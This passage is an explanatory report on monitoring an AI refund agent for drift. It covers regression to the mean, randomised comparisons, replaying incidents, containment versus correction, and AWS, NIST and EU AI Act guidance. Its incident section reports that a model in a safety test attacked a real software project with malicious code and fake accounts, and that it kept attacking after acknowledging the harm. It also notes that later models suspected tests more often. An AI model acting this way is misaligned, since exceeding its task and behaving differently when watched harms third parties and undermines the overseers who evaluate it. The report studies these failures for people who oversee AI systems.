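An operator who adds a line to the refund agent's prompt after the 5.5% day will look at the next day's figure to see whether the line helped. That figure will probably be lower even if the line did nothing.

### Improvement after a bad day

Suppose the operator corrects the agent after every day when its rate of rule-breaking is above 4.88%, which is one standard deviation above average. If the process is stable, the rates on those days average 5.3%. The next day is a fresh draw from the same process, so its expected rate is 4%. A correction that has no effect therefore appears to remove 1.3 points, or a quarter of the rule-breaking, and the rate will be lower the next day 92% of the time.

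Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The operator picked the day because its result was bad, and part of such a result is usually bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next day. Even if half of the excess persisted, perhaps through the agent's memory, the expected fall without any correction would be about 0.7 points.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman met the same problem while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli air force. He told them that praise works better than punishment. One instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised a good manoeuvre and better after he shouted at them for a bad one. His observation was correct, but cadets tend to perform closer to their average after an unusually good or bad attempt, whatever anyone says to them. Kahneman had each instructor throw two coins at a target behind their back. Those who did best on the first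 throw mostly did worse on the second, and those who did worst mostly improved.

An operator who tightens the prompt after bad days and loosens it after good ones would learn the same false lesson, that tightening works and loosening backfires.

The agent's long-run average is a better baseline than the bad day, but the comparison needs more than a week of data. Weekly averages have a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points, so an average of 3.7% in the week after the edit could easily be due to chance. It could also be due to anything else that changed that week.

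### How people react to noisy signals

Experiments suggest that people often see a change where there is only noise. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed students series of ten red or blue balls that a computer drew at random. Each series started with a bin of mostly red balls, and before any draw the computer might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. The students knew the chance of a switch (from 2% to 20% per draw) and the mix of colours in the bins (from 60:40 to 90:10). With this information, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a switch has happened.

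In the first study, 40 students estimated that probability after every ball and earned money for accuracy. When switches were common and the bins very different, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points, but it raised them by 12. When switches were rare and the bins similar, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by 2. The students reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, so the study shows that they adapted too little to the differences between conditions, not that they generally overreacted.

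For the second study, Massey and Wu chose series for which the right final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every condition, so random errors should have been similar across conditions. But the 32 students tended to estimate too high when signals were noisy and switches rare, and too low when signals were precise and switches common.

The third study is closest to an operator's decision, because its 50 students had to choose a colour for the next ball instead of adjusting an estimate. They changed their predictions 42% more often than someone following Bayes' rule would have. The best policy was to start predicting blue once the probability of a switch from the red bin to the blue one passed 50%. Students first predicted blue when that probability averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable condition, and 90% in the most precise and changeable one.

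People respond mainly to the signal, and too little to how reliable it is and how often things change, which Massey and Wu call "system neglect". *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026), which shares an author with the original, reports the same pattern. In its main experiment, 30 people treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were only 6.5%. A blue ball from the 60:40 bins should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, but participants roughly doubled the odds. With the 90:10 bins, they multiplied the odds by 3.5 instead of 9.

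On the earlier figures, if there was a 1% chance that the refund agent's rate had jumped to 6.6%, the 5.5% day should raise that chance to only about 2%. An operator who misjudged both the prior chance and the evidence as these participants did would put it at about 10%. This is a rough extrapolation from an experiment with coloured balls, and operators have more at stake than the students did. But a small shop's daily chart is noisy and its agent may rarely change, and both conditions favour overreaction. A business with 100,000 runs a day may be at greater risk of reacting too slowly just after a supplier replaces its model.

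Experience may not break the habit. In the first study, the students learned after each series whether a switch had happened. They improved early in the session, but the neglect persisted to the end. Operators rarely get such clear feedback, and regression to the mean makes their needless corrections look effective.

### Letting chance choose the version

An operator can measure a correction's effect by running the old and new versions side by side and assigning each request to one of them at random. Both versions then get a similar mix of customers, and a slow server affects both. Suppose a business with 100,000 runs a day makes an edit that has no effect, then compares the day before with the day after. With the day-to-day variation assumed earlier, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.43 points. If each version instead handles 50,000 runs on the same day, the standard deviation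 falls to 0.12 points.

The number of runs each version needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal versions, and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

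| Change to detect | Runs per version | Days at 500 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking falls from 6% to 4% | 1,860 | 8 |
| Task success falls from 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 15 |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 55 |
| Rule-breaking falls from 4% to 3.8% | 147,000 | 588 |

The effect in the second row is about the size of the drop Anthropic found from the length limit in Claude Code. The last row is the effect of one added instruction in the earlier example of a growing prompt. A small shop can't measure the benefit of such an instruction in a reasonable time, so it would do better to test larger changes, such as rebuilding the payment step.

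The table also shows how a trial can detect a benefit and miss a harm. With 1,860 runs per version, the shop would have only an 18% chance of detecting the rise in wrongful refusals, so finding "no significant increase" would be weak reassurance. The shop can instead decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate, and adopt the new version only if the results rule out a larger one. Ruling that out may take a longer trial than detecting the benefit.

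The operator should write down all the measures before the trial starts, including those the correction might harm. Picking them afterwards from a long list would risk the same false alarms as watching 50 charts. For the refund agent, the main measure could be rule-breaking, and the likely harms are wrongful refusals and unfinished runs. Every assigned run has to count, including those that crash or time out, because a version can break fewer payment rules just by stopping before the payment step more often.

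In a random comparison, the two versions shouldn't share a memory, because the old one may learn from the new one's cases. Customers who write several times should get the same version each time. The grader shouldn't be told which version it is grading, and people should check a sample of its grades for each version, because its error rate can differ between the two.

A cautious operator may want to send only 10% of requests to the new version at first. That limits the harm if the correction goes wrong, but detecting the fall from 6% to 4% would then take about 8,800 runs in total instead of 3,720.

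Regression to the mean can also mislead an operator who picks the best result at the end of a trial. Suppose the shop tests five new prompts on 1,860 runs each, and none has any effect. On average, the best prompt will still show a rate about half a point below 4%, because the shop picked the one with the luckiest results. A second trial of that prompt on new requests would remove the advantage.

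### Giving both versions the same tasks

A comparison needs fewer runs if both versions attempt the same tasks, because a hard task then counts equally against each. Score a task +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if their outcomes match. Let D be the share of tasks with different outcomes, and δ the difference between the success rates. The scores have mean δ and variance D − δ², so the number of tasks needed is about

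n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

For the same fall from 70% to 67%, the formula again gives 3,760 tasks if the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, in which case they would differ on 43% of tasks. If they differ on only 15%, it gives 1,300 tasks, and running both versions on each takes 2,600 runs instead of 7,520. An agent's own inconsistency limits this saving, because even identical versions would disagree on some tasks. Liu and colleagues' repeated runs disagreed on 12% to 20% of tasks.

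For a refund agent, pairing means giving both versions of the agent the same saved requests and a dummy payment tool. This works well when the customer sends one complete message. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so the operator has to simulate the customer or stop after one turn. A randomised trial on live requests avoids this problem, which is a reason to follow the paired test with one.

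### Replaying an incident

A rare but serious failure may not occur often enough for a trial to measure. If the agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 runs without a repeat to be 95% confident that a fix had lowered the rate at all. It can be quicker to restart the agent from the moment before the failure and see what it does with the fix in place.

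In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model also had internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how it attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, even if a fix did nothing, ten new runs from the beginning would all be clean about one time in ten.

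Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", as if he or she were part of the exercise. If it attacked because of a simple misunderstanding, correcting the misunderstanding should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by going back to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier work that lets a model continue a long task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated its tools' responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

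The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. The explicit instruction clearly helped, but with so few runs, the true rate with it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's request, so an instruction there might work better or worse.

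They also asked the model about its situation separately from the task. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, yet it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Anyone who tested the clarifications only by questioning the model would have concluded that they worked. An operator can make the same mistake by asking the refund agent whether it should check identity before paying. The agent may give the right answer and still pay first when a customer is pressing for the money.

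A replay also has weaknesses. The researchers had to reword the original summary, which misleadingly described real people as simulated, so even their runs without clarifications didn't exactly repeat the incident. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

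Even an agent with a clean record can have avoided misbehaving for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in that evaluation either, but the main explanation in its reasoning was practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. It might have gone further if the obstacles had been smaller. If a refund agent stops making wrongful payments in the week after a prompt edit, the operator should check that the payment tool was working that week.

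The operator could replay one of the refund agent's failures by restoring the conversation to just before the wrongful payment, connecting a dummy payment tool, and running the old and new prompts 25 times each. The old prompt has to be included because if it repeats the mistake only twice in 25 runs, a clean result with the new prompt proves very little. The operator should also replay similar cases in which payment was correct, because an instruction that blocks every payment would pass the first test. A replay covers only one route to the failure, so it can provide stronger evidence that a fix doesn't work than that it does.

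### Comparing each version with the original

Suppose the shop now tests every update against the version it is using, and adopts the update unless the test shows that it is significantly worse. The agent can still get steadily worse, because an update that is slightly worse can pass the test and become the version that the next update is tested against.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this risk in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They borrowed the name "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and later become the comparison for the next drug. In their simulations, simple approval policies regularly let a medical algorithm's accuracy decline through successive updates. Policies that controlled the rate of bad approvals across the series largely prevented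 this, while still approving most useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same, and an operator of agents can't count on such stable conditions.

Suppose each of ten updates to the refund agent raises its true rate of rule-breaking by 0.3 percentage points, and the shop tests each update against the version before it, with 1,860 runs per version. Each test has only about a 6% chance of detecting the rise, so all ten updates have a roughly even chance of passing. After all ten, the agent breaks a rule in 7% of its runs. A test of the same size that compared the tenth version with the original would detect the difference 98% of the time.

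The shop could keep the original version running on 5% of requests, which would give it 2,250 runs over 90 days. Those customers would get an older agent, which would be hard to justify if an update had fixed a serious fault. In that case, the shop could run the original only on saved requests, with a dummy payment tool.

Even that may be impossible, since suppliers can withdraw the original model within months. The shop can prepare by saving the original's transcripts on a fixed set of requests, then having the current grader score them alongside the latest version's. This removes differences between graders, although the saved requests will gradually become less like new ones. The shop can also run the original prompt on the current model, which would show whether years of added instructions still help.

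## How should an operator respond to a sign of drift?

Suppose the refund agent can also close customers' accounts, and one day it permanently deletes the data of a customer who only wanted a refund. On the rule-breaking chart, this is one failed run out of 500, which raises the day's rate by 0.2 percentage points. The agent may always have had a small chance of doing this, perhaps once in 20,000 runs, or once every 40 days. If so, the deletion is common-cause variation. But the operator can't collect more data on this failure unless the agent deletes another customer's account.

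A serious objection to restraint is that some of an agent's acts are irreversible and do more harm than months of small errors. In the funnel experiment, by contrast, no single miss is a disaster, and the experimenter can always drop another marble. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents are likely to recur.

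The objection shows that the operator must do something today. It doesn't show that the operator should change the prompt.

### Containment and correction

One event can justify containment, because containment works even if the operator doesn't know the cause. If the operator removes the agent's permission to delete accounts, the agent can't delete any more, whether the mistake came from a new model version, an ambiguous message or bad luck. A correction only works if it fits the cause. An instruction never to delete an account without a clear request might help if the agent misunderstood the customer. If the account tool confused two customer numbers, the instruction would reassure the operator without preventing another mistaken deletion.

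Containment also avoids the main harm of over-adjustment, which is added variation. The drawback is lost service, which adds up if the operator pauses the agent after every false alarm. It makes sense to restrict the agent only as much as is needed to stop the harm, and to set a date for reviewing the decision. Removing one permission is usually better than switching off the whole agent, which could also leave the shop with no record of some customers' payments.

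Before changing anything, the operator should save the prompt, the model's version number, the agent's memory and the tool logs. Anyone who later investigates why the agent deleted an account, for example, will need to know what state it was in at the time.

### How sure does the operator need to be?

Let P be the probability that something has really changed, M the cost of missing that change, and A the cost of acting needlessly. Waiting has an expected cost of P × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × A. The operator should therefore act when

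P × M > (1 − P) × A

which is the same as

P > A/(A + M)

M is the extra loss from waiting instead of acting now, so it is smaller if the action might not work or if the chart will soon show the change anyway.

On the 5.5% day, there was about a 2% chance that the underlying rate had jumped to 6.6%. Such a jump would add 13 broken rules a day. If each costs the shop $20, the loss is $260 a day, or $520 over the roughly two days the jump would take to show on the control chart. Suppose the proposed line in the prompt makes the agent turn away two valid requests a day, at $30 each. Over those two days, that would cancel $120 of the benefit, leaving M at $400. If the rate hasn't changed, the line will probably stay in the prompt anyway, costing $5,400 over 90 days.

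The operator would need to be 93% sure that a change had occurred before adding the line. If the chance were only 2%, adding it would be justified only if waiting would cost more than $260,000. But a five-minute look at the log of recent changes costs about $5. If it would reveal the cause, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a change is above 1%, even when the evidence is too weak to justify an edit.

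In the deletion case, suppose there is a 5% chance that something has changed and that, if it has, the agent would delete ten more customers' data before staff found the cause. At $5,000 per customer, M is $50,000. Removing the permission for two days and having staff close accounts by hand costs $300, so the operator should do this whenever P is above 0.6%. At 5%, it would still be right if the damage were only a fifth of the estimate.

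Containment also removes the urgency of a correction. Once the agent can't delete anything, each extra day of investigation costs $150 in staff time and no longer risks $50,000. The shop can take a week to find the cause, and has little reason to rewrite the prompt overnight.

### When the rate is stable but too high

An operator uses the cost rule to compare a real change with no change, but even a stable process can be too dangerous to leave alone. One deletion every 40 days, at $5,000 each, costs an average of $125 a day. Having staff close every account costs $150 a day, so permanent containment would cost slightly more than the deletions, though a redesign could be much cheaper.

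The shop could change the agent's permissions so that an employee has to approve any deletion it requests. Or it could change the tool to hide an account for 30 days before erasing it, so that a wrongly deleted account could be restored if the customer complained in time. Training suits a fault that appears with many tools, because then the problem probably lies in the model's judgment.

The operator can test the new tool the same afternoon by deleting a dummy account and restoring it. Showing that a new instruction prevents deletions takes far longer. If each run has a chance p of a deletion, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. At 500 runs a day, a clean month is 15,000 runs, so the rate could still be one deletion in 5,000 runs, or one every ten days. The operator would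 need 60,000 clean runs, or four months, to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 20,000.

Runs without the delete permission don't count towards that total, since the agent couldn't have deleted anything. Runs by an earlier model may not count either, so just after an upgrade, three clean years can be weak evidence of how the new model will behave.

Counting deletions is just as uninformative after one has happened. One deletion in 90 days is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 19 days to one every five years. If the average is one every 40 days, the chance of a second within a week is about one in six. The operator can learn more by reading the transcript or replaying the run from just before the deletion than by counting.

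### The order of work

The first step is to check the measurement, because every later step is pointless if the reading is false. The operator can have the grader re-score its fixed set of old transcripts, check that all of the day's runs reached the logs, and read some of the failures. For a single severe act, such as deleting a customer's record, this may take only a minute, because the operator can look for the record in the database.

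If the act was severe, the operator should contain the agent next, without waiting for a thorough check, because they can easily restore any permissions they removed if the alarm turns out to be false.

The operator then splits the results by version, tool and user group. A fault may affect only a small part of the traffic, as OpenAI found when it traced the goblins to one personality, and correcting it for everyone would then be unnecessary for most runs. But rates in small groups vary widely. If the operator divides 500 runs into 20 groups of 25, one or two groups will typically have at least three times the average rate by chance. It therefore helps to use a few large groups and choose them in advance.

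Next, the operator looks for a dated change that could have caused the problem. The log should include the shop's own edits, changes by suppliers, changes to the grader and events such as a sale. If something changes on 30% of days, an operator who looks back over three days will find a change about two times in three, even when nothing is wrong. Timing alone therefore isn't enough, and the change should also explain why one group got worse and the others didn't. For example, an update to the gift-card tool can't easily explain more failures among customers who paid by bank transfer.

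The operator can now choose a response.

| What the operator finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dated change fits the timing and the affected group | Revert it | The earlier version has a known record, and going back also tests the diagnosis |
| The rate is stable but too high | Redesign | No particular day has a cause to correct |
| The rate wanders, and a setting has a known effect on it | Make a small adjustment | Part of each error will persist, and the operator can judge the size of the correction |
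| The rate is stable and acceptable | Leave the agent alone | An adjustment can only add variation or side effects |
| The alarm is clear, but nobody can find a cause | Keep any containment and continue looking | A guess could hide the evidence |

Reverting isn't always possible. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, or the drift may come from a lasting change in what customers want. The shop then has to either redesign the new process or accept it.

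It is best to make only one correction at a time. If one edit lowers the rate of the unwanted behaviour by a percentage point and another raises it by the same amount, an operator who makes both will see no change and may discard the useful one. The exception is containment after a severe act, when the operator can remove several permissions at once and then restore them one by one.

Correcting one system can also affect others that use its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. An update that makes the scores more accurate could make the alarms less reliable, because their maker tested them with the old scores. Similarly, if a fraud-detection system reads the refund agent's notes, the shop should also check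 that system after any change to the agent.

The last step is to decide whether the old baseline still applies. A redesign or a new model needs new limits. After a reversion, the old limits should apply again, and if the rate doesn't return to within them, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. Either way, the baseline should exclude the days when the fault was active.

### The refund agent at 5.5% and at 9%

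On the 5.5% day, the operator first has the grader re-score the old transcripts, and the scores are unchanged. The worst of the 27 or 28 failures is a $35 overpayment, so there is nothing to contain. Failures are slightly higher than usual for both new and returning customers, and for most types of request. The log shows no changes in the past week. The operator leaves the prompt alone and adds the day's figure to the CUSUM, which will raise an alarm if the following days are also bad.

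If one of those failures had been a $5,000 payment to a stranger, the operator should have suspended large payments that day, even though the rate was within its limits.

Whether 4% is acceptable is a separate decision. At $20 each, twenty broken rules a day cost the shop $400 a day. If rebuilding the payment step would cost $15,000 and prevent half of them, it would pay for itself in 75 days.

Now suppose the rate is 9%, or 45 broken rules. According to the counting formula, a stable agent would have a day this bad less than once in a million days. Something has almost certainly changed, though it could still be the grader. The operator re-scores the old transcripts, finds no difference, and then confirms that a few of the failures are real overpayments. Wrongful payments are happening about twice an hour, so the operator sends every refund above $40 to an employee for approval.

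Splitting the results shows that 29 of the failures came from 100 gift-card refunds, which usually produce about four. The other 400 runs had 16 failures, their usual number. The operator can therefore narrow the containment by requiring staff approval only for gift-card refunds and letting the agent handle the rest.

The log shows that the supplier updated the gift-card tool the previous evening. The new version returns the card's original value instead of the amount the customer spent, and the agent has been refunding the larger figure. This explains both the timing and the affected group. The shop switches back to the old version, tests it on saved requests with a dummy payment tool, and then lets the agent handle gift cards again. Over the next few days the failure rate for gift cards returns to about 4%, and the shop keeps the old control limits.

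Adding a line to the prompt would have been a poor response here too. The instruction to verify identity first has nothing to do with the overpayments. A warning to be careful about amounts might have made the agent refuse valid refunds of every kind, while the tool kept supplying wrong figures.

### What AWS and NIST advise

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends some of the same steps. Its *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to measure normal variation, including seasonal patterns, and suggests control charts for detecting departures from it. It doesn't explain what to do after detecting one.

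AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* is more specific to agents. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data, displaying anomalies alongside dated changes, and handling anomalies by type. Performance anomalies go to automated investigation, behavioural ones to human review, and security-related ones to immediate escalation. This keeps staff from treating every alarm as an emergency. But if an agent deletes an account using a permission it legitimately has, the deletion could be classed as a behavioural anomaly and wait in a queue for review. It would be safer to sort anomalies by how much harm they could do in the next hour than by type.

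AWS also recommends updating the baseline continually, with a weekly window for agents that developers are still changing and a monthly or longer one for stable agents. With a weekly window, the refund agent's rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week without triggering an alarm and pass 5% within three months.

Neither AWS guide covers over-correction. The agent guide lists "misdirected remediation" as a risk, meaning that a team may fix the wrong thing if it confuses a change in users' requests with a change in the agent. But in that case something has actually changed. A team could follow all of this advice and still edit the prompt after every false alarm, particularly since AWS describes drift detection as a way to identify when agents need retraining or reconfiguration.

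NIST's workshops came closest to the problem when an attendee asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. Rao and colleagues record the question but don't answer it. The funnel experiment suggests part of an answer. If the operator edits the prompt every night in response to the chart, the chart shows the combined effect of the agent and the edits, and no longer shows how the agent would behave if left alone. A dated record of every edit would at least let someone separate the two later.

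Another attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For the refund agent, the shop could decide in advance that any employee on duty may remove a permission, but only the person responsible for the agent may change its prompt. That would make containment quick and correction slower, which suits their different risks.

### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on these questions, but many don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

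The position on monitoring and incident reports is less clear. Those duties are in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't cover. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the duties may have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

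Once the rules apply, they will separate containment from correction in a similar way. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a business to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used according to its instructions. The business must also inform the authorities and the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The business doesn't have to know the cause before taking these steps.

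The provider must then investigate serious incidents and take corrective action. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report within 15 days of learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Pausing the system and saving a copy would be allowed, but a provider could easily break this rule by editing the prompt several times on the night of an incident to see what helped.

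Corrections can have legal consequences. Schnurr explains that a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, even if the change improved it. If another business made the change, that business takes on the provider's duties.

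It's often hard to tell which corrections would count. In Schnurr's example, a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants might retrain the system on the past year's applications or change the scoring weights on the supplier's settings page, and either could shift the system's risks. Schnurr also lists new tools, prompts that unlock new abilities, and changes to filters or human oversight as possible triggers. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count.

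The possibility of a reassessment raises A, the cost of needless action in the cost rule, so it should discourage edits in response to noise. It could also discourage useful corrections. Systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply will mostly stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers a reason to leave known faults alone.

A provider can reduce this problem by planning corrections before the original assessment. For example, it could document that it may restore an earlier tested version or move the limit for human approval anywhere between $40 and $120, and show that the system complies across that range. An operator could then respond quickly to a real change without improvising.

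The EU AI Act contains no warning against over-correction. It defines the purpose of monitoring as identifying "any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions" (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). The word "necessary" leaves room for doing nothing, but the definition doesn't explain when that is right. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which may add detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

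Regulators' questions could also encourage visible corrections. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how they had changed their practices in response. These questions are reasonable after severe incidents, but a company that expects them after every bad week may prefer to have a change to report. For the refund agent's 5.5% day, the operator's record could instead list the checks, state that they found no cause, and give the running total at which the shop would look again.
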